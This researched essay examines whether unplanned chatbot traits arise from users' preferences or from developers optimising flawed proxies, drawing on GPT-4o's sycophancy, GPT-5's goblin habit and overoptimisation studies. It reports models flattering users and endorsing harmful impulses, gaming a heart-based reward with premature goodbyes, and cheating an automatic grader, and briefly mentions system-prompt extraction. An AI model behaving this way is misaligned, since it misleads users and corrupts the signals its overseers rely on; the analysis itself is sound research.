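# Telling user-driven selection from developer Goodharting when AI models change

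## How user feedback reaches a model, and the terms of the dispute

An AI chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that a developer trains on a great deal of text and then adjusts until its answers suit its users. Developers repeat this adjustment often, and the product may keep its name while the underlying model changes. Each state of the model that the developer trains and releases is a version. Each version has traits, which are stable tendencies that an observer can measure, such as how often it praises the user. Developers change many traits deliberately, but others change without anyone at the company asking for it.

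Flattery is the standard case. Suppose a developer adds users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores that guide training, and the next version of the model starts to flatter. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports roughly this about an update to GPT-4o. The developer chose the measure and users gave the ratings, but nobody asked for flattery. One explanation is that the developer optimised a poor measure, and that poor measures usually produce results like this. Another emphasises the users, whose preferences selected flattery from the many ways the model could have behaved. Both explanations may be true of the same case.

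### Where user feedback acts

User feedback reaches a model most directly through training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, a scoring system rates them, and an update makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is a reward signal. Whatever users contribute to it (ratings, choices between two answers, return visits) is a user signal.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned user feedback into a reward signal. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers gathered a million examples, raised the share with hearts to a tenth, and trained a second model to predict how likely a reply was to receive one. They then used this prediction as a reward alongside two others, with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3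 on safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts. In a live trial with at least a million prompts for each variant, the 0.1 weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the 0.3 weight by 28%. The model's tone grew more cheerful, but it also began saying goodbye to people who had not finished talking. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the 0.1 weight and 2.8% with the 0.3 weight. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one.

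The researchers chose the measure and set the weights. They preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. Users, not the researchers, decided what to reward with a heart, and Han and colleagues give this as one reason the signal's effects are hard to interpret.

Developers also use user signals after a model is trained, to decide whether to release it. In an A/B test, a developer gives a candidate version to a small share of users and compares it with the current one. OpenAI says it looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, among other things. The test informs the release decision but doesn't change the candidate. Developers may also be able to screen candidates without live users. Han and colleagues averaged their predicted-heart score over 10,000 fixed prompts for ten iterations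 of Meta's model, and the averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts recorded in live trials. They propose using the score, which is based on past users' reactions, together with other checks to block releases that would do worse.

After release, a developer may keep or retire a version based on whether people choose to use it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers when users objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). When OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It also said that feedback from people who liked the model's warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so a version can influence its successors even if it is retired.

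The remaining route is the reuse of outputs. Developers fine-tune new versions partly on responses that existing models wrote, so the new versions can pick up habits from those responses. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a loop for a habit of mentioning goblins. Users influence the loop when they choose which outputs are reused. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for a prompt, and the user asks for one of them in higher resolution. A public dataset, JourneyDB, collects the pictures that users picked, and developers may train later models on it.

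Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this leads. Write pₜ(x) for the probability that generation t of a model produces output x, and r(x) for the value users place on x. A user who sees K candidates picks each with a probability proportional to exp(r). If the next generation trains only on the picks, then for large K

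pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r) over the outputs of generation t).

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of one output against another by the exponential of the difference in their value. If one response in ten flatters at the start, and users value flattering responses 0.2 more than others, the odds of flattery grow by a factor of 1.22 each round, and after twenty rounds about 86% of responses flatter. Ferbach and colleagues prove that t rounds of this amount to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training on people's judgements, with a pull back towards the original model that weakens as 1/t. The process optimises the users' preference even though the model never has access to r and nobody has to write the preference down or know what it is.

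The calculation assumes that users' tastes are fixed and that the model trains only on their picks. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets users' tastes drift towards whatever the model shows them. The system can then settle in many different places, and an output with a large enough early advantage comes to dominate. If every round includes a large enough share of reference data, the system settles in the same place wherever it started. The developer controls that share, so even in this loop users alone do not determine the outcome.

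### Selection among responses and selection among versions

A reward signal selects among responses within a single training run, while trials and retirements select among whole versions of a model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent, the stepwise adjustment of a model's parameters to improve its score, to the development of one organism. It compares choices by developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban to the evolutionary forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces.

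The comparison has limits, since Hammond and colleagues also apply the word "selection" to training, calling gradient descent the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful models. A more useful contrast is how finely each process selects. The training run at Meta took on the order of 10,000 steps with a batch size of 128, and the procedure kept the best of four candidate responses to each prompt, which is enough sorting to affect the choice of a single word. The same team's comparison of finished models covered ten iterations. A developer who releases or withdraws a version accepts or rejects all its traits together, including both the flattery and the better arithmetic, and a user who stays with a version also accepts them all.

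Training and release can be hard to separate in practice. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the coding-tool company Cursor updated its Composer model using people's reactions to it as they worked. Each cycle takes about five hours and involves collecting interactions with the current version, converting them into reward signals, adjusting the model's parameters, testing the result and deploying it. Because every cycle both trains the model and releases a new version, a trait that grows slightly stronger each time will look like a product of training or of release, depending on where one draws the boundary of a training run.

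### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Developers cannot directly measure whether an answer benefited someone, so they optimise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Hearts are a proxy, and Han and colleagues say they do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives the usual wording of Goodhart's law, the standard warning about proxies: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodharting means optimising a proxy until it no longer tracks the goal it stood for.

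Goodharting varies in severity. In the weak form, the correlation between proxy and true goal fades to zero among candidates whose proxy scores exceed a high threshold, so raising the threshold further doesn't help. In the strong form, the correlation among these candidates turns negative, so a higher threshold makes the average result worse. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*, which form appears depends on how common very large gaps between proxy and goal are. At Meta, the helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight on hearts and by 16% with the larger, though helpfulness scores are also a proxy.

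In an everyday example, university administrators cannot easily observe good teaching, so they use students' ratings of instructors to help decide promotions and pay. *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation* (Stroebe, 2020) argues that students give better ratings for lenient grading and light work, and that instructors, who need the ratings, provide both. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) offers unusually clean evidence on ratings as a proxy for good teaching, because the United States Air Force Academy assigns students to instructors at random. Students of higher-rated instructors did better in the introductory course but worse in the later courses that built on it. The calculus instructor who ranked last by later results ranked sixth in the ratings. Lenient grading cannot explain this, since the mathematics staff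 graded exams jointly. Carrell and West suspect the cause is how instructors taught the course. The evidence on leniency from Harvard is more anecdotal. The share of flat A grades there fell from 60.2% to 53.4%, and Fox News reported that some instructors said their ratings had also dropped.

The roles are split as in the chatbot case. Administrators chose the form and decided what would depend on the ratings, and students filled it in. Goodhart's law explains why the ratings stop tracking good teaching, but it does not predict which way the teaching will drift. Predicting that requires knowing what students like. If the students filling in the same form liked hard problem sets, the same administrators would end up with a different faculty.

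### What makes it selection

A trait undergoes user-driven selection when it spreads or lasts because users favour the responses or versions that have it, which requires more than users liking the trait. For versions, biology supplies a fairly exact test. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ (variation), they survive and reproduce at different rates according to how they differ (differential fitness), and parents and offspring are correlated (heredity). Lewontin first stated this correlation for fitness and later, more usefully, for the traits themselves. Where all three principles hold, the population will change.

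Flattery meets the conditions if versions differ in how much they flatter, later versions flatter because earlier ones did, and flattering versions stay in use, or serve as the basis for new ones, more than the rest. According to *Evolutionary Pressures*, a textbook page on AI safety, AI development in general likely meets all three, but flattery in particular may not. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, applies the conditions to one trait at a time, and a verbal habit might pass from version to version without affecting which versions last. He also largely agrees with those who deny that culling alone, where some individuals die and none reproduce, is evolution by natural selection. If he is right, retiring the less popular chatbot is not enough, because something must also descend from the one that stays.

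Lewontin's conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting. He points out that they do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, which could be cultural or genetic, or why some variants contribute more to the next generation than others. Godfrey-Smith adds that the standard summaries do not distinguish natural from artificial selection, and that preference and choice play a key part in many cases that biologists call natural. Selection can result from a drought or from a breeder's choices, even if the breeder never meant to change the breed. Showing that flattery meets Lewontin's conditions would therefore not show what part, if any, the developer played in it.

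When a model unexpectedly develops a trait, whether a developer chose it and whether users selected it are separate questions. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, the model began issuing broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which no developer wanted and no user preferred. The cheerful tone at Meta is nearly the opposite case. The researchers had noticed that hearts tended to go to encouraging replies before they chose hearts as the signal, and users then rewarded cheerfulness. The superfluous goodbyes are harder to classify, because users did give hearts to goodbyes, though presumably not to goodbyes in the middle of a conversation.

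## Two documented cases: flattery in GPT-4o and goblins in GPT-5

OpenAI has published explanations of two unplanned changes in ChatGPT's behavior. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. From November 2025, successive models in the GPT-5 series mentioned goblins more and more often. In both cases, most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which was at fault, and outsiders cannot examine the training runs.

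### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and shipped five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. For each update, staff tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them in one model and evaluated it for release. The model first learned to imitate good answers written by people or existing models, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. It then went through reinforcement learning, where the reward signals included correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should act.

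The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own. For user feedback, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was a sensible signal to want, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before release, the candidate did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said this one felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such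 as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good metrics over a few testers' impressions. It launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision. It had therefore used users' reactions twice, as ratings during training and as trial results when deciding on the release.

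The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Willison's (2025) favourite example came from a Reddit user who reported that ChatGPT had called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and recommended investing $30,000 in it. OpenAI was more concerned that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

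OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of its two explanations, that same week. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. This remedy still relies on users' judgements, but ones made after using the model for longer.

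In its fuller explanation of 2 May, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that this likely amplified the shift.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the two mechanisms fit together. Let P be the primary reward, U the reward from users' ratings and w the weight on the ratings, so that training maximises

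(1 − w) · P + w · U.

Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a plain answer on P and two points higher on U. The flattering answer then scores higher overall when w is above one third (2w > 1 − w). If users were indifferent to flattery, it would score lower at every weight below 1. Weakening the primary reward therefore reduces the penalty for flattery, but something else has to reward it. Users' ratings are the obvious candidate, though the calculation would be the same if that reward came from another part of the update.

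OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change "may have played a part". It reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a general effect. The company published no experiment that repeated the training with one change removed at a time. Trying every combination of the three named changes would take eight training runs, and OpenAI says there were other changes too. In separate tests before launch, each change looked beneficial, but the company had no release test that would have shown how much each one increased flattery.

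Part of the cause may also lie outside training. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's system prompt from before and after the rollback. The earlier prompt reportedly included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and try to match their "vibe". If that instruction contributed to the flattery, some of the flattery had nothing to do with ratings. A prompt can also restrain behavior learned in training, so OpenAI's use of a new prompt to limit the damage does not prove that the old one was a cause.

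The April update may also have strengthened flattery that was already there. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe these emails as one of the first signs of trouble in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The emails don't measure flattery, but they make it harder to attribute all of it to a reward signal that OpenAI says it introduced with the April update.

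### Goblins, November 2025 to April 2026

OpenAI discovered the goblins by accident. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but did not say how common the words had been before. It did not find the increases especially alarming at the time, and it says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

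GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, brought a much larger increase. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, pants2 complained that the word "goblin" came up in almost every conversation, quoting phrases such as "legal goblins" and "the important goblin". OpenAI investigated again and found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. ChatGPT lets users pick from several personalities, each of which adds its own instructions to the system prompt. The Nerdy instructions told the model to be an enthusiastic, playful mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language.

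The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. In OpenAI's figures, goblin mentions rose from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality, but fell under Efficient and Professional. If the model had simply picked up a fashion from the internet, the increase should have been more even across personalities.

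The prompt could explain part of the pattern, since a model asked to be playful may well mention goblins, but it could not explain why the numbers kept rising from one model to the next. Researchers therefore used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to examine responses that models had written during reinforcement learning. They compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word, and checked how each reward signal had scored them. The signal OpenAI had built to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. The company says it had been rewarding creature metaphors without knowing it.

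This did not explain the goblins in conversations where nobody had selected Nerdy, because OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. The researchers tracked mentions during training with and without that prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For instance, if mentions with the prompt grew from one response in a hundred to one in ten, mentions without it might grow from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

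The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison cannot fully establish it. Another reward that favoured whimsical language everywhere would also raise both rates together, and OpenAI has not published a training run that removed only the Nerdy reward. The two rates grew almost equally during training, but in actual use, mentions under Nerdy multiplied about forty times while mentions under the default personality rose by less than two thirds. These measurements cover different prompts and periods, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that something limited how much of the habit reached ordinary conversations.

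An experiment outside OpenAI shows that this kind of transfer depends heavily on a model's earlier training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach small models to mention goblins. A model trained only under a persona prompt mentioned goblins in 63.8% of responses under that prompt and 0.4% under others. When they first trained a model to mention goblins without a persona prompt, and then trained it under the persona, the rate under other prompts reached 68.0%. Most of that came from the first step, which alone produced a rate of 46.4%, but the persona training added another 21.6 percentage points. Without the first step, the persona training had barely affected responses under other prompts.

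Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona which influences all the others, and that the effects of training spread when training alters this shared part. Across fifteen training prompts and four behaviours, habits generally spread further when the training prompt evoked a persona close to the default. The goblin experiments did not use reinforcement learning, but a separate test on programming problems did. A model trained under a programmer's prompt learned to cheat the automatic grader, and it cheated in 53.6% of its answers even under a prompt that told it not to. A reward applied under one prompt can therefore change behaviour under another, as OpenAI supposes, although the programmer's prompt was presumably much closer to an ordinary assistant than Nerdy was.

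### The feedback loop and GPT-5.5

OpenAI also described how reusing a model's outputs as training data could reinforce such a habit. A reward for playful style raises the scores of some responses that happen to mention goblins, so the model produces more of these responses, and more of them end up in the supervised fine-tuning data. Researchers searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

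Training a model on its own outputs may not be enough to make a habit grow. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested seven traits, including sycophancy, by fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples to give it a trait and then repeatedly training it on its own outputs. Further rounds mostly left the trait about as strong as the first round had made it. A loop that amplifies a trait probably needs a step that selects among the outputs. In the calculation by Ferbach and colleagues, users made that selection by picking the outputs they preferred. In OpenAI's account of the goblins, the selection step is the reward for playfulness, and the company does not mention users choosing which responses went into the fine-tuning data.

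OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became much rarer in GPT-5.4's responses. The drop is weak evidence about the model itself, because Nerdy had produced two thirds of the goblin mentions. Moving its users to other personalities would remove about that many even if the model's parameters stayed the same.

GPT-5.5 is the more revealing case. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) announced its release on 23 April. The model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI excluded GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the old reward, the reused responses or both may have produced the habit again. Whether GPT-5.5 inherited the habit from earlier versions depends partly on which of these produced it.

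Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. Willison (2026) published the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI later published a command for users who wanted to run Codex without the instruction.

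People outside the company could confirm the increase but had trouble reproducing it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written before OpenAI gave its explanation, quotes the model-comparison site Arena, which had plotted creature words across successive GPT models and seen the rise in its own traffic. Arena used no instruction against creatures. The post then tested five models with short, single questions. GPT-5.5 produced no goblins in ten attempts to name a creature beginning with G, or in ten replies about fantasy and adventure. The post took this as evidence that the habit did not come from feedback training, and its author conceded the point once OpenAI's explanation appeared. The models had been using goblins as metaphors, and short factual or one-word answers leave little room for those. A test can miss a trait if its prompts don't resemble the conversations in which the trait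 appears.

OpenAI says it has removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. It does not appear to have published goblin counts for GPT-5.6 or any later model, so outsiders cannot tell how well these changes worked. A fall in goblin mentions would not show whether the reward or the reused data had mattered more, because OpenAI changed both. Users have since noticed other habits. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* (August 2026) describes a rise in unprompted swearing.

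### What users contributed

OpenAI intended neither the flattery nor the goblins. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update went out, and nobody designed the Nerdy reward to promote goblins. But a trait can be unintended without users having selected it. Users' ratings went into the training that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, though how much they contributed is unknown. OpenAI traces the goblins to a reward it built itself, and mentions no ratings, trials or usage figures among the causes.

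People's preferences might still have played a part. Before OpenAI explained the goblins, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of the people who rate answers for training liked goblin imagery. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) describes the training as rewarding responses that human evaluators ranked highly. OpenAI's post does not mention human evaluators or explain how the Nerdy reward arrived at its scores. If people did supply the judgements behind that reward, they may have been hired raters. Their tastes would then have shaped the model, but this would not be selection by its users.

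Users did choose the Nerdy personality, and some enjoyed the results. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and told it that they liked its goblins, after which goblins appeared in every other reply. The model was responding to what the user had said earlier in the same conversation. Such a remark changes later versions only if the developer trains on the conversation or a rating of it.

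The complaints about goblins are limited evidence against user selection. They show that some users disliked the habit, but people also ridiculed GPT-4o's flattery within days of its release, even though trial users had liked the model. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, some users objected partly because they found its successor cold. Users can disagree about a trait, and the same person may enjoy it at first and tire of it later. Determining whether users selected a trait requires knowing whose reactions the developer collected, when, and whether they affected training or release.

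## First view: whoever picks the measure has chosen the result

The developer decides which user reactions count and how. On the first view, this means the developer has chosen the traits that result, even the unplanned ones, because users' tastes can change a model only through some measure of them.

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o fits this view well. OpenAI decided to turn thumbs ratings into a reward, chose how much that reward would count and how long to train, and released the model despite some testers' doubts. Users made none of these decisions. They clicked thumbs-up to rate a single answer, and had no say in whether OpenAI would treat that rating as a vote on how the next model should behave.

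Meta's experiment with hearts gives the argument some empirical support. The model's outputs included goodbyes more often as the weight on hearts rose. The users' judgements were identical each time, and the difference came from the weight the researchers had set.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Research on Goodharting also focuses on the developer. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a regulator who pursues a goal through a metric, and distinguish four kinds of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. For a chatbot, the regulator is the developer and the metric might be users' ratings.

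Regressional Goodhart happens because no metric is exact. If the metric equals the goal plus random error, the candidates with the highest scores will tend to have large errors as well as real merit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the effect. If the goal G and the error Z are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, then

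expected G, given a score of m = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z)).

When the goal and the noise in the score vary equally, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better. A thumbs-up might likewise reflect partly how much an answer helped and partly how pleasant it was to read, so a developer who selects for thumbs-ups also gets some extra pleasantness. But in this model the goal still rises with the score, only more slowly. Regressional Goodhart could explain why GPT-4o was less helpful than its ratings suggested, but not why it got worse.

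Extremal Goodhart happens when selection pushes a system outside the range where the metric tracked the goal. The regulator may have learned too simple a relationship between the two, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. Or the relationship may change, as when the wind exceeds a gauge's limits and the readings come out too low. In ordinary conversation, a warmer, more agreeable answer may often be better, but a model that takes agreement much further can end up recommending a $30,000 investment in an absurd business.

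Causal Goodhart happens when the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests were correlated partly because some students were better at taking tests, so after the coaching one score is less useful for predicting the other. In the crudest case the regulator changes the metric directly, like a teacher who alters the grades. Praise may be an example of causal Goodhart if it earns a thumbs-up without helping anyone. The goodbyes at Meta are a clearer example, since the end of a conversation causes both hearts and goodbyes, and saying goodbye early doesn't make a conversation more satisfying.

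Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. For example, in a story of doubtful accuracy, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Users who rated GPT-4o had no obvious reason to mislead OpenAI. The model might count as the second agent if it flattered people to score well, but OpenAI did not suggest this in its explanations of the update.

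Extremal and causal Goodhart therefore describe the flattery best. Telling them apart would require knowing how much users benefited from answers with different amounts of flattery. In both, the regulator's own actions break the link between the measure and the goal, which seems to support the first view. But Manheim and Garrabrant classify failures from the regulator's side. Their scheme includes other people only as agents who work against the regulator or respond to its incentives, and someone who sincerely enjoys flattery and rates it highly is doing neither.

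### How hard to optimise

The developer also decides how strongly to optimise for the measure, and optimising lightly for a flawed measure can help even when optimising heavily for it does harm. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, as a stand-in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

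At first the gold score rose along with the proxy score. Later it fell while the proxy score went on rising. In best-of-n sampling, where a model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d · (α − β · d).

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would originally have written, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting point at d = α/β, so optimising beyond that gives worse answers than the original model gave. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which moves the peak further out. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still fit when they used 60,000. They attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart.

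*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that overoptimisation is also a problem in direct preference optimisation and can begin before the model has gone through the data once. This method trains a model on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. A table in the paper attributes each common failure of preference training to "specific design choices", which is close to the first view.

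Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a developer can safely optimise a model against a proxy. Suppose the proxy learns from M comparisons, and the developer lets the model move a distance K from its starting point (K is the square of d). The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The developer should therefore let K grow only about as fast as log M, because going further risks overoptimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41%. Results from experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted curve closely.

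If picking the measure fixes the result, a developer should be able to predict the result from the measure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tried this with a small language model. They made eight edited copies of a reward model, which gave more or less credit for headings, bullet points, closing summaries and lists of resources. They then trained six starting models against each copy, and against an unedited control. Before any of these runs, they forecast the changes with the rule

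change in a feature ∝ Cov(feature, new reward − old reward),

where the covariance is across different answers to the same prompt. A feature should become more common if the answers that have it tend to gain most from the edit. Two of the eight edits made answers run to extreme lengths, and a rule fixed in advance excluded them. For the other six, the researchers got the direction right in all 20 cases where their forecast was the same for every starting model. After they fitted the scale, the forecasts accounted for 82% of the change in headings, bullet points and length.

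They predicted harm less well. They ranked the edits by how much each would widen the gap between proxy and gold scores. This ranking was accurate for the first 30 training steps, but by step 200 the true order had reversed. The order did hold for three real upgrades to the reward model. A developer can therefore find out which habits a measure will encourage without necessarily learning whether those habits will make the model better or worse.

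In these experiments, a gold model stands in for people, and its scores are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that in practice there is also a gap between the labels people give and what they actually want, which is important in the flattery case. More data and larger proxies help a developer predict the labels, but if users do give flattery a thumbs-up, a better proxy will only predict this more accurately.

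Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace sycophancy to this gap. They prove that optimisation increases agreement with users' false beliefs only if agreeing answers already have an advantage among those that score highly. They treat a bias as a mistake in the specification when the reward comes from an objective check, such as a proof checker, and as a trace of what people favoured when the reward comes from their preferences.

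A defender of the first view can accept this, because it was still the developer who amplified the preferences. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep sycophancy from rising. A developer can therefore use people's ratings without amplifying the preference for agreement in them.

### The domestication argument

The covariance rule that Wang and colleagues used is also the part of evolutionary biology's Price equation that describes selection. It applies equally whether a breeder or a drought does the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that this difference matters a great deal when predicting what AI will be like. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had argued that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection and will therefore tend to produce selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that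 the conditions establish very little by themselves, since dogs also evolve under them and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient.

They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces to describe what the conditions leave out. Godfrey-Smith places processes along several dimensions instead of just sorting them into natural selection and everything else. These dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in traits, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident. Some evolving populations are therefore closer to the textbook case than others. Most computer viruses, for example, are marginal because they multiply at different rates but do not mutate.

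AI development is a marginal case of Darwinian evolution in several respects. Companies borrow from one another, so lines of descent mix, and engineers sometimes redesign a system instead of modifying it slightly. Boudry and Friederich attach most importance to how far intelligent agents direct which variants arise or survive, and they think control over survival has the larger effect. The more foresight goes into these decisions, the less Darwinian the process becomes.

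Domestication is the obvious biological example of directed evolution, and biologists usually judge whether a species is domesticated by whether people control its reproduction. Farmers decide which cattle breed, but most house cats choose their own mates, so many biologists regard cats as only partly domesticated. By this criterion AI models are thoroughly domesticated, because people decided to develop and release each one. GPT-5, for example, did not emerge from GPT-4 competing and copying itself in the wild.

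In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry applies the argument to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that needs much less human involvement. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the new version on programming benchmarks. Nobody designs the individual modifications, but Boudry still considers this breeding because people set the benchmarks, which largely determine which agents have offspring. His reasoning is very close to the first view, with the benchmark as the measure.

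The domestication argument is about people in general, whereas the first view is about developers. Boudry and Friederich say that consumers exert the main selection pressure in a market. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* lists consumers and regulators alongside designers and programmers, although it says that humans decide which systems to develop and release. Boudry describes sycophancy as a result of combined pressure from companies, regulators and consumers. Domestication may rule out blind selection, but it does not show who chose a trait. Critics also dispute whether so many separate selectors resemble breeders.

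### Judging a model by its outward behaviour

A developer may also control a model's release without understanding the model. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that as AI grows more complex, even breeders will inevitably be limited to "phenotypic" evaluation, which judges only outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, a tester who examines 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million conversations.

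Boudry concedes in *What Does AI Want?* that this is probably true and "not without risk", but he answers that nearly all breeding has worked this way. People selected dogs for their appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. He and Friederich had already acknowledged in their joint paper that such breeding can go wrong. For instance, potato varieties sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

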